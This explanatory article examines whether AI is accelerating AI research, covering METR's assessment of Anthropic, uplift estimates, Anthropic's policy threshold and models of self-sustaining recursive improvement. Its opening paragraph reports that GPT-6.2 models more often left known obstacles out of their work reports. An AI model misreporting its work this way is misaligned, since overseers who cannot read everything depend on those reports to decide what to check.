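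According to the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, that model and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This matters for all the supervised work, because a researcher with a dozen agents running cannot read everything they produce and depends on their reports to decide which results to check.

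## Is AI making AI progress faster?

AI is probably speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI caused most of the difference. The estimate has a wide margin of error and depends largely on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish. Across all companies, the best public models improved about as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

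People often confuse three quantities when discussing whether AI speeds up AI progress: the code a laboratory produces, the useful research each person does, and the rate at which models improve. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output. The acceleration factor compares the rate at which models improve with the rate in an earlier period, and it is the relevant figure for superintelligence.

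In the autumn of 2026, three measures of Anthropic's speedup differed widely. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each added on average over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model guessed they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic's models' benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before.

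These figures can all be right, except perhaps the staff's guess. Much of the extra code may do little for research, and faster researchers still have to wait for training runs.

### Trials with developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure directly how much AI speeds up software developers. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

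The slowdown has little bearing on late 2026, since the tools of early 2025 could not work alone for long and these developers already knew their code very well. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up matters more. They were skilled and had just done the work, so a laboratory's staff could also be badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* covers data from a larger trial of developers that began in August 2025. Those who had also taken part in the original trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished them an estimated 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to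 do without it.

This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured speed-up is zero. Agents also make working time harder to measure, because when a developer starts an agent on one task and turns to another, it is unclear how much time to count for each.

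A survey doesn't require anyone to give up their tools, but it again relies on beliefs that may be mistaken. METR (2026) ran one in May and called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considered them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The survey asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced, because the answers can differ a lot. Someone who builds a chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the chart was never worth ten hours of their time, they have not produced ten hours' worth of value.

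### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how much more research was implied by the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic had reported for the second quarter of 2026 (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier.

In the simplest version, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and output depends equally on code and on everything else:

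output = code^½ × other work^½

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This relationship, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, has diminishing returns, since each doubling of code raises output by only about 41%. More code means more results to interpret and more decisions about what to try, and the researcher still does that work at the old speed.

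A researcher's output rises by a factor of only two to four, depending on how well code can substitute for other work, provided that people move their time to wherever it is most useful. If extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher whose coding now takes almost no time can spend the whole day on the other half of the job, which doubles output. If code can replace the other work entirely, the researcher spends the whole day producing code, and output quadruples. This fits Kwa's conclusion that uplift from coding agents was above two in every model he tried.

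The share of a researcher's time spent on coding matters more. The same formula gives an uplift of 2 if coding took a third of that time, and 1.7 if it took a quarter. Anthropic divides AI development into engineering and research, and engineering includes building infrastructure and overseeing training as well as writing code. Coding was probably well under half of the job for some staff.

The assumption about quality is the weakest. If half of the new code were padding, useful code output would have increased fourfold and the uplift would fall to 2. April's 800 bug fixes and Anthropic's own caution about the eightfold figure also suggest that useful output grew less than eightfold.

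The method gives a less plausible result for the later figure of 45. Its square root is 6.7, which would mean that researchers more than doubled their output from one quarter to the next. Part of the jump may come from a change of measure. The filing gives an average, which a few engineers running many agents can raise, whereas the eightfold figure described a typical engineer. Lines of code also become a worse measure of work as they get easier to produce, and by the autumn they were very easy to produce.

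Kwa presented the assumptions and the conclusion as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed. He also said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. The square root is easy to check, so the important disagreement is about whether the amount of useful code also grew eightfold when the total amount of code did.

Progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers' labour, so even if researchers do get 2.8 times as much done, models would not necessarily improve 2.8 times as fast. For illustration, if labour and compute contributed equally in the same kind of formula, and compute grew no faster than before, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 2.8).

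### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's models to find out how fast they were improving. It had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could use, which included compute data, scores for unreleased models, about 15 interviews, and the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency, its headcount and its spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive.

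METR was reasonably independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). However, it relied on Anthropic's staff to collect much of the data and do some of the analysis.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score had grown before and after October 2025:

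acceleration factor = yearly growth since October 2025 / yearly growth before October 2025

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval accounts only for the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines, and not for the possibility that the scores measure capability poorly or that the earlier period was a misleading baseline.

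METR's analysis included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that including them made METR's figure higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for a released model, Haiku 5.5. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate.

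Readers can't repeat most of this work because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's roughly 100-page report. METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, though METR was free to state them and to disclose that dependence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's admission that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project came to believe in a doubling.

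The two findings differ in quality. The growth in AECI comes from a calculation that METR described and tested, although outsiders don't have the scores. The overall estimate is the judgement of well-informed people who disagreed with each other.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The most obvious alternative cause is compute, but METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. A laboratory that triples its training compute every year may still improve its models at a steady rate, but compute would have to grow faster than before to make them improve faster.

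METR's best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

METR reached its conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez lists these as a hiring spree, a lot of new data and a big research breakthrough. Any of them could have started the speed-up, but she reports that they could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled out each one.

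In one of the examples staff gave METR of how AI helped, which Rodriguez quotes, an employee said the company had found promising lines of research only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and keep whatever worked. Progress could plausibly speed up this way even while people still choose what to try and what to keep. If one idea in twenty works, a team that goes from trying one idea a week to trying ten will find a good one about every two weeks instead of every twenty, as long as it has the chips to run the experiments.

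Rodriguez also finds the timing persuasive, because the speed-up began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. I put less weight on that coincidence than she does.

METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. If so, AI explains the start of the speed-up less well than the rest.

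The staff polls are weaker evidence still. The average answer of 12 came from informal polls on Slack and was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR pointed out that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Two engineers who each work twelve times as fast may both be waiting for the same chips. The polls show that staff found the newer model much more useful, but not whether the acceleration was 1.3 or 3.

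### A steeper line or a single jump?

Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. When the philosopher Toby Ord allowed for such a jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez considers his reading of the scores the strongest pushback she has seen.

Over a short period, a one-time jump in capability can look like a lasting speedup. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year, and one unusually large training run adds another 9. That year's gain is 19 points, as if the pace had nearly doubled, but the next year's gain will be 10 again. The jump at Claude Mythos Preview was certainly large. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of the model, converted its gain on the index into almost three doublings of METR's time horizon within two months,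 which would have taken the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. METR's own test could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

If Mythos had been a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, adding models from the following months should have lowered the estimate. Instead, it rose from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a step at Mythos with no other change could explain the public models, but not the unreleased ones. This evidence weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it, because the new models cover only a few months and may also have come from larger training runs.

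Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to the charge that METR simply misread a graph, but it relies on evidence that Ord cannot examine.

Even Ord's figure is an acceleration. It falls just outside the confidence interval for AECI and inside METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3. The dispute is therefore over whether Anthropic's pace rose by about 40% or about 90%, which greatly affects how soon any given capability arrives.

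### Catching up, and tasks that are easy to grade

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. According to Rodriguez, METR said this could be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than they had. A company that is behind can improve quickly for a while by copying ideas that others have shown to work, even if the leaders are advancing no faster than before.

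METR also acknowledged reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. That would inflate the estimated acceleration, which is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one. If a normal earlier rate would have been 20% higher than the one METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. This is some evidence for the finding, since he began as a sceptic and anyone can check the data he used. But public data can't include the three unreleased models, so his check supports the general finding more than the exact size of the speed-up.

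The most serious objection to METR's estimate is that AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. These are also the easiest tasks for laboratories to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Models might therefore be improving twice as fast as before at gradable work but hardly any faster at messier work, such as deciding whether to spend another month on a puzzling result. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

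An index can also miss progress. METR noted that models' mathematics scores had not sped up much, even though AI was by then helping to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. METR said it might also have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen again and AI was still taking over more research tasks. The errors could go in either direction, but they don't simply cancel out. The messy tasks matter more than the mathematics for judging whether AI can run a research programme.

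### Why the public frontier looks steady

Epoch AI's index of public models shows no doubling in the rate of progress in 2026. By Epoch's figures, the best score grew by about 14 points a year from September 2024. The score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the whole frontier had sped up in October 2025 as much as METR says Anthropic did, the best score in September 2026 would have been close to 180.

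Some of the difference comes from which models each index covers. Epoch can score only models that outsiders can use, but much of METR's evidence for a continuing speed-up came from models that Anthropic had not released. Epoch also tracks the best score from any company, so faster progress at Anthropic would not raise it while Anthropic was still catching up.

The two indexes also contain different tests. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, could not get a clear explanation of why they diverge. His best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He thinks Anthropic's is the one to watch, because coding agents are what would speed up further research. This is a good reason to watch it for early signs of feedback, but not to treat it as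 a measure of AI progress in general, since coding ability could rise faster while other abilities keep improving at the same rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration, in 2024. Three of its four measures sped up at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. So a new training method can sharply speed up progress without AI doing the research. Anthropic's speed-up could have started in a similar way, which is one reason to take METR's doubts about late 2025 seriously.

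The fourth measure, built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, followed a single straight line throughout, with no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on working under such tight limits. If that is right, whether an index shows acceleration can depend on which tests it uses.

Faster growth in METR's time horizon would not necessarily mean that researchers were improving models faster than before. Todd describes a common expectation that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months.

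Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a more direct challenge in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with its models rapidly becoming better researchers. In November, two months after his article, OpenAI reported a success rate on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks that was double the rate in March. Some of that gain could reflect better delegation, whereas a fixed test gives each model the same problems.

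Naam's point also concerns what models can do alone, while METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from people using AI as an assistant. An assistant that writes and runs experiments quickly can help a researcher a great deal even if it fails the same hard research problems as last year's model. METR's findings do not cover OpenAI, and nobody has made a comparable outside assessment of it or Google DeepMind.

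The steady public index and the doubling at Anthropic are therefore compatible for now. If METR is right and Anthropic was not merely catching up, the best score on Epoch's index should start to rise faster once companies release models as strong as the ones METR saw. If it still rises by about 15 points a year after that, Ord's reading or the catch-up explanation will be much more plausible.

### Anthropic's own threshold

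Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, gives it a formal reason to measure how much AI accelerates its progress. The policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's help with research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

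In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low. In its May review, METR objected to the staff survey's sample size, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and said that in its experience people answer such questions inaccurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR was able to ask the company more than two dozen questions about it.

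METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. This objection turned out to matter more. If METR's November findings are right, the pace doubled while people were still making the most important contributions.

By August, Anthropic had narrowed its position. Its risk report accepted that progress had sped up, but "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez points out that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The gap between that and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card then put it at 1.7.

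The next statements came in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a document for investors that a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The original version dates from 26 October. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR's report appeared three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the report, thought that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

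On 10 November Anthropic agreed, saying in a second amendment that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company added that it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

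Zinner sees no contradiction, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* likewise treats the change as a reassessment of risk, not the result of a new technical discovery. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expected AI to double the pace, since misleading investors carries legal penalties, but poor evidence that it had already done so. Those penalties encourage a company to disclose a risk early, though a claim of rapidly improving technology may also appeal to investors.

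Because the threshold counts only the speedup "attributable to AI", the measured case is a closer call than the headline figure suggests. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is below the threshold. With METR's upper figure of 3, the same calculation gives about 2.1, which is above it. The public evidence is not enough to settle whether AI's contribution has passed the threshold.

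Anthropic had a practical reason not to wait for a clearer measurement. It told investors that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Estimating the rate of progress takes months of new models, and the company may have used those models to build the next ones before the estimate is firm. On the day METR published, ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised to release the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. By 10 November the company had declared the threshold met, and according to Rodriguez it had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

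## When would the acceleration sustain itself?

AI progress would keep speeding up without extra people or chips only if AI got better at research faster than research got harder. A rough calculation from September 2026 found that each gain in AI's ability was raising research productivity by a little over half the amount needed for this. The figure was rising, but its inputs are too uncertain to show whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

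### Full automation without an explosion

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research and the laboratory never buys another chip. Its chips run 1,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double algorithmic efficiency. If this also halves the compute needed to run each researcher, the same chips can now run 2,000.

The pace of progress depends on how much work the next doubling takes. If it takes twice as much work as the last one, the larger workforce will finish it in another year, and progress will continue at the old rate. If it takes three times as much, the workforce will need eighteen months, and later doublings will take even longer. If it takes only 1.5 times as much, the workforce will need nine months, and the intervals will keep shrinking.

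The laboratory is fully automated in all three cases, but its progress accelerates in only one. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden study a similar situation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). In their model, replacing people with AI gives software progress an initial jump, and the returns to further research determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

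### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that makes this precise. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ determines how much faster a larger workforce makes progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

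The exponent on A sets how past progress affects new progress. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the exponent is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency increases the amount of efficiency the same researchers add each year by 0.4%. Because efficiency itself is 1% higher, its growth rate falls by about 0.6%. After a tenfold rise in efficiency, a team of the same size would improve it at a quarter of the original percentage rate.

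The growth rate holds steady only if this elasticity is exactly 1 and rises only if it is above 1. Cunningham and his co-authors cite Bloom and his colleagues, who found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Adding AI to the equation

In Jones's model, better algorithms don't do any research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute and contributes to research alongside human labour. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms.

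To find the strength of a loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it. Let s be the self-feedback from Jones's equation, f the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and g the response of research output to capability. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates if

s + f × g > 1

If the total is below 1, efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls. At 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

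For illustration, take s = 0.4, f = 1.0 and g = 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the acceleration fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and g rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself.

The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. A tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate by about a fifth if the total is 0.9 and raises it by about a quarter if the total is 1.1. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain takes about two years, and growth in a laboratory's budget over that time could easily hide a change of that size. But if the total stayed at 1.1 forever, efficiency in the equation would become infinite at a finite date.

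### How a burst ends

The total may not stay at 1.1, because elasticities can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think a temporary acceleration, which they call a "growth spurt", is likely because AI will probably help much more with some parts of model development than with others.

Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the compute used by the second process reduces the total from 100 to 75. The next halving reduces it to 62.5, and the one after that to about 56. The total can't fall below 50, however much AI improves the second process. Each halving therefore raises overall efficiency by less, and the feedback weakens until AI can also improve the first process.

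Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Shortages of data, compute or human judgement could also weaken the loop.

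An acceleration could also continue in algorithms without spreading to most of what people want from AI, because the core loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Superintelligence requires broad capabilities, and the condition for those to accelerate as well has an extra term for how the effect of better algorithms on them changes over time. If that term were −0.2, the total of 1.1 for algorithms would become 0.9 for broad capabilities. AI's progress could then keep accelerating at optimising code while slowing down at messier work.

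### The 15% threshold

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine everything that goes into research, including people, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, into a single quantity called research effort. The condition for the core loop then becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

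When algorithmic efficiency has been growing steadily, the return to research is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. Research effort then has to double each time efficiency doubles for progress to continue at the same pace.

They take the last term from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount. On the scale they use, this gives an elasticity of 6.5.

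The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would need to get at least 15% more research done by switching to it.

Nobody has measured that response directly. Cunningham and his colleagues make a rough estimate starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadruples over 16 points, it grows about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

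They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. The uplift also applies to labour, which is only part of research effort. If labour contributed half, as in the square-root formula Kwa used, a fourfold gain in labour would double research effort, and the 9% would fall to about 4%.

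The 9% could be too low mainly because it is an average. AI's help with research was close to nothing at the start of the period and substantial by the end, so the latest points probably added more than the early ones. For example, if staff productivity doubled over the last five points, each of them added about 15%.

A different method gives a similar answer. It treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one, which makes the middle term the product of two numbers: how much capability is worth relative to extra copies, and the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Cunningham and his co-authors put the first number between 0.15 and 0.3, using estimates from 2023 that they consider out of date. Even at 0.3, more than half of research spending would have to go to running AI to reach the threshold. They had almost no data on the share but thought it was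 still low. The share may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged these limits and called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several ways an acceleration could die out and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

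### What METR's November findings change

METR published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks after the paper's date. Taken at face value, the staff's newer guess that AI made them 12 times as productive would raise the 9%, but it probably would not raise the average to 15%. The average would reach 15% only if Anthropic's best internal model were no more than about 18 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 was already 16 points ahead.

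It is harder to tell whether the most recent gains meet the threshold, because the staff's guess had doubled in a few months. A doubling within four or five index points would be enough, and the best public score rises that much in about four months. But the guesses come from informal polls and cover only people's work.

METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. The finding therefore does not show that the speed-up could sustain itself, which would require it to continue even if outside inputs stopped growing. A laboratory could pass the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, a doubling of the pace by AI, without meeting this requirement.

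The finding also undermines part of the September calculation. The return to research equals the ratio of the two growth rates only while algorithms improve at a steady rate. If METR is right, Anthropic's algorithms were no longer improving at a steady rate, and a new estimate would need to separate a rising return from a rapid increase in research effort.

### How large are the returns to software research?

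The return of 1 is uncertain, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table shows the result of their formula for each, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
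| 2.5x (pretraining, frontier-sized models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x (pretraining, the value they used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10x (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a tenfold gain in efficiency per year, the threshold falls below 9% and the feedback would already be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. However, that estimate doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold per year. Combined with a tenfold gain in efficiency, this should have added about 25 index points a year, but the best public score has risen by only about 15. A threefold gain implies 16 to 18 points, which is much closer. If we keep the tenfold gain and lower the value of each doubling to match the observed growth, the threshold is about 12%.

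If newer algorithms mainly help very large training runs, past gains in efficiency partly depended on growing compute, and a laboratory with fixed compute could not expect the same gains. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If they expected no new chips, they might look for other kinds of algorithms.

Records of other software cover longer periods. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, uses test results for the chess program Stockfish, among other sources. Daniel Eth and Davidson examined the returns to AI research in a 2025 report. Cunningham and his co-authors interpret both works as evidence that software progress does not accelerate through self-feedback alone. This does not settle whether it would accelerate once AI did the research.

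Eth and Davidson argued that it could, and Davidson has since estimated the chances. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself. In a forum post about *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson guesses that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Those years are measured at the recent pace of progress, which includes growth in compute, but the explosion would have to achieve the same progress through software alone. These judgements are about a future in which AI already does all AI research, so they don't conflict with the finding that feedback was too weak in 2026.

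Most such models assume that λ in Jones's equation stays constant, so going from a million AI researchers to two million speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. This is a serious objection to any calculation that extends the historical evidence to millions of AI researchers, since all of that evidence comes from human-sized workforces. According to the article, though, automated research would probably still produce a technological explosion.

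### A reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number to describe how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements to AI:

R = χ × a / σ

The gain a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements lead to larger ones over successive development cycles if R is above 1, and their effects die away if it is below 1.

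Burtsev's condition is closely related to that of Cunningham and his co-authors. Rearranging s + f × g > 1 gives f × g / (1 − s) > 1, which, like theirs, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. In the illustrative example, this ratio is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, when the acceleration fades and 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, when it sustains itself.

Burtsev also accounts for the time each cycle takes. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research system, the extra progress cannot double faster than every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between. In his basic model, more money and staff can speed up progress without changing R, so the speed of progress doesn't show whether R is above or below 1. The acceleration can also sustain itself with people involved throughout, as long as they don't hold back too much of AI's contribution.

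Burtsev simulated several feedback strengths with a six-month cycle. He set the case without feedback so that AI reaches his first threshold, broadly human-level competence, 24 years after 2026. His second threshold represents superintelligence. The peak values of R come from his formula.

| Gain a | Highest R | Years to first threshold | Years to second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
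| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The dates have no value as forecasts, because Burtsev chose both thresholds and the strength of feedback for illustration, and nobody has estimated today's R. The pattern is more useful, because it suggests that an acceleration that could not sustain itself might still matter a great deal. Even with R far below 1, feedback brings the second threshold forward by 22 years.

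With a gain of 3, R rises barely above 1 and falls back well before the first threshold, because Burtsev assumes that research gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach. The brief period above 1 still leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would have been. A major scientific discovery could also raise the limit and start another burst.

Feedback can also pass between companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and each improvement at one leads to another 0.4 improvements at the other through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined R is 1.1. An estimate for Anthropic alone could therefore miss feedback that sustains acceleration across the industry. Some of this exchange would stop if companies became more secretive.

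### When AI pays for its own compute

Companies earn more money from more capable AI and spend much of it on chips, which they use to make AI more capable still. Compute bought with AI revenue is therefore part of the feedback, although the analysis so far has treated compute as an outside input. An acceleration that depends on this compute can still be self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to include this economic loop:

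f × g / (1 − s) + y × (t + d) + f × y × (e + k) / (1 − s) > 1

The first term is the core loop from before. The letter y is the response of revenue, or of the whole economy's output, to AI capability. The second term covers spending on training compute and data, where t and d are the responses of capability to each. The third term covers spending on research compute, where e is the response of algorithmic research to experiment compute and k is its response to the compute that runs AI researchers. The formula assumes that a 1% rise in revenue raises the yearly additions to compute and data by 1%.

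In the earlier example where the acceleration faded, the first term was 0.83. Suppose y is 0.2, t is 1.0, d is zero, and e and k add up to 0.3. The second term is then 0.2 and the third is 0.1, for a total of 1.13. The laboratory would slow down with a fixed supply of chips, but here it keeps accelerating. If y were only 0.1, the total would be 0.98 and the acceleration would still fade.

The second term can exceed 1 even if AI contributes nothing to research. A company could then accelerate by selling better AI and using the revenue to buy more chips to train the next model. Companies have used their products to help finance larger training runs for years.

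Cunningham and his co-authors have not yet calibrated this version, but their figures are enough for a crude calculation. They put AI companies' revenue growth at around threefold per year. The index rises 15 points a year, so revenue grows by about 7% per point. Multiplying this by the elasticity of 6.5 gives about 0.5 for the second term. The 9% estimate gives nearly 0.6 for the first term, so their sum is already slightly above 1.

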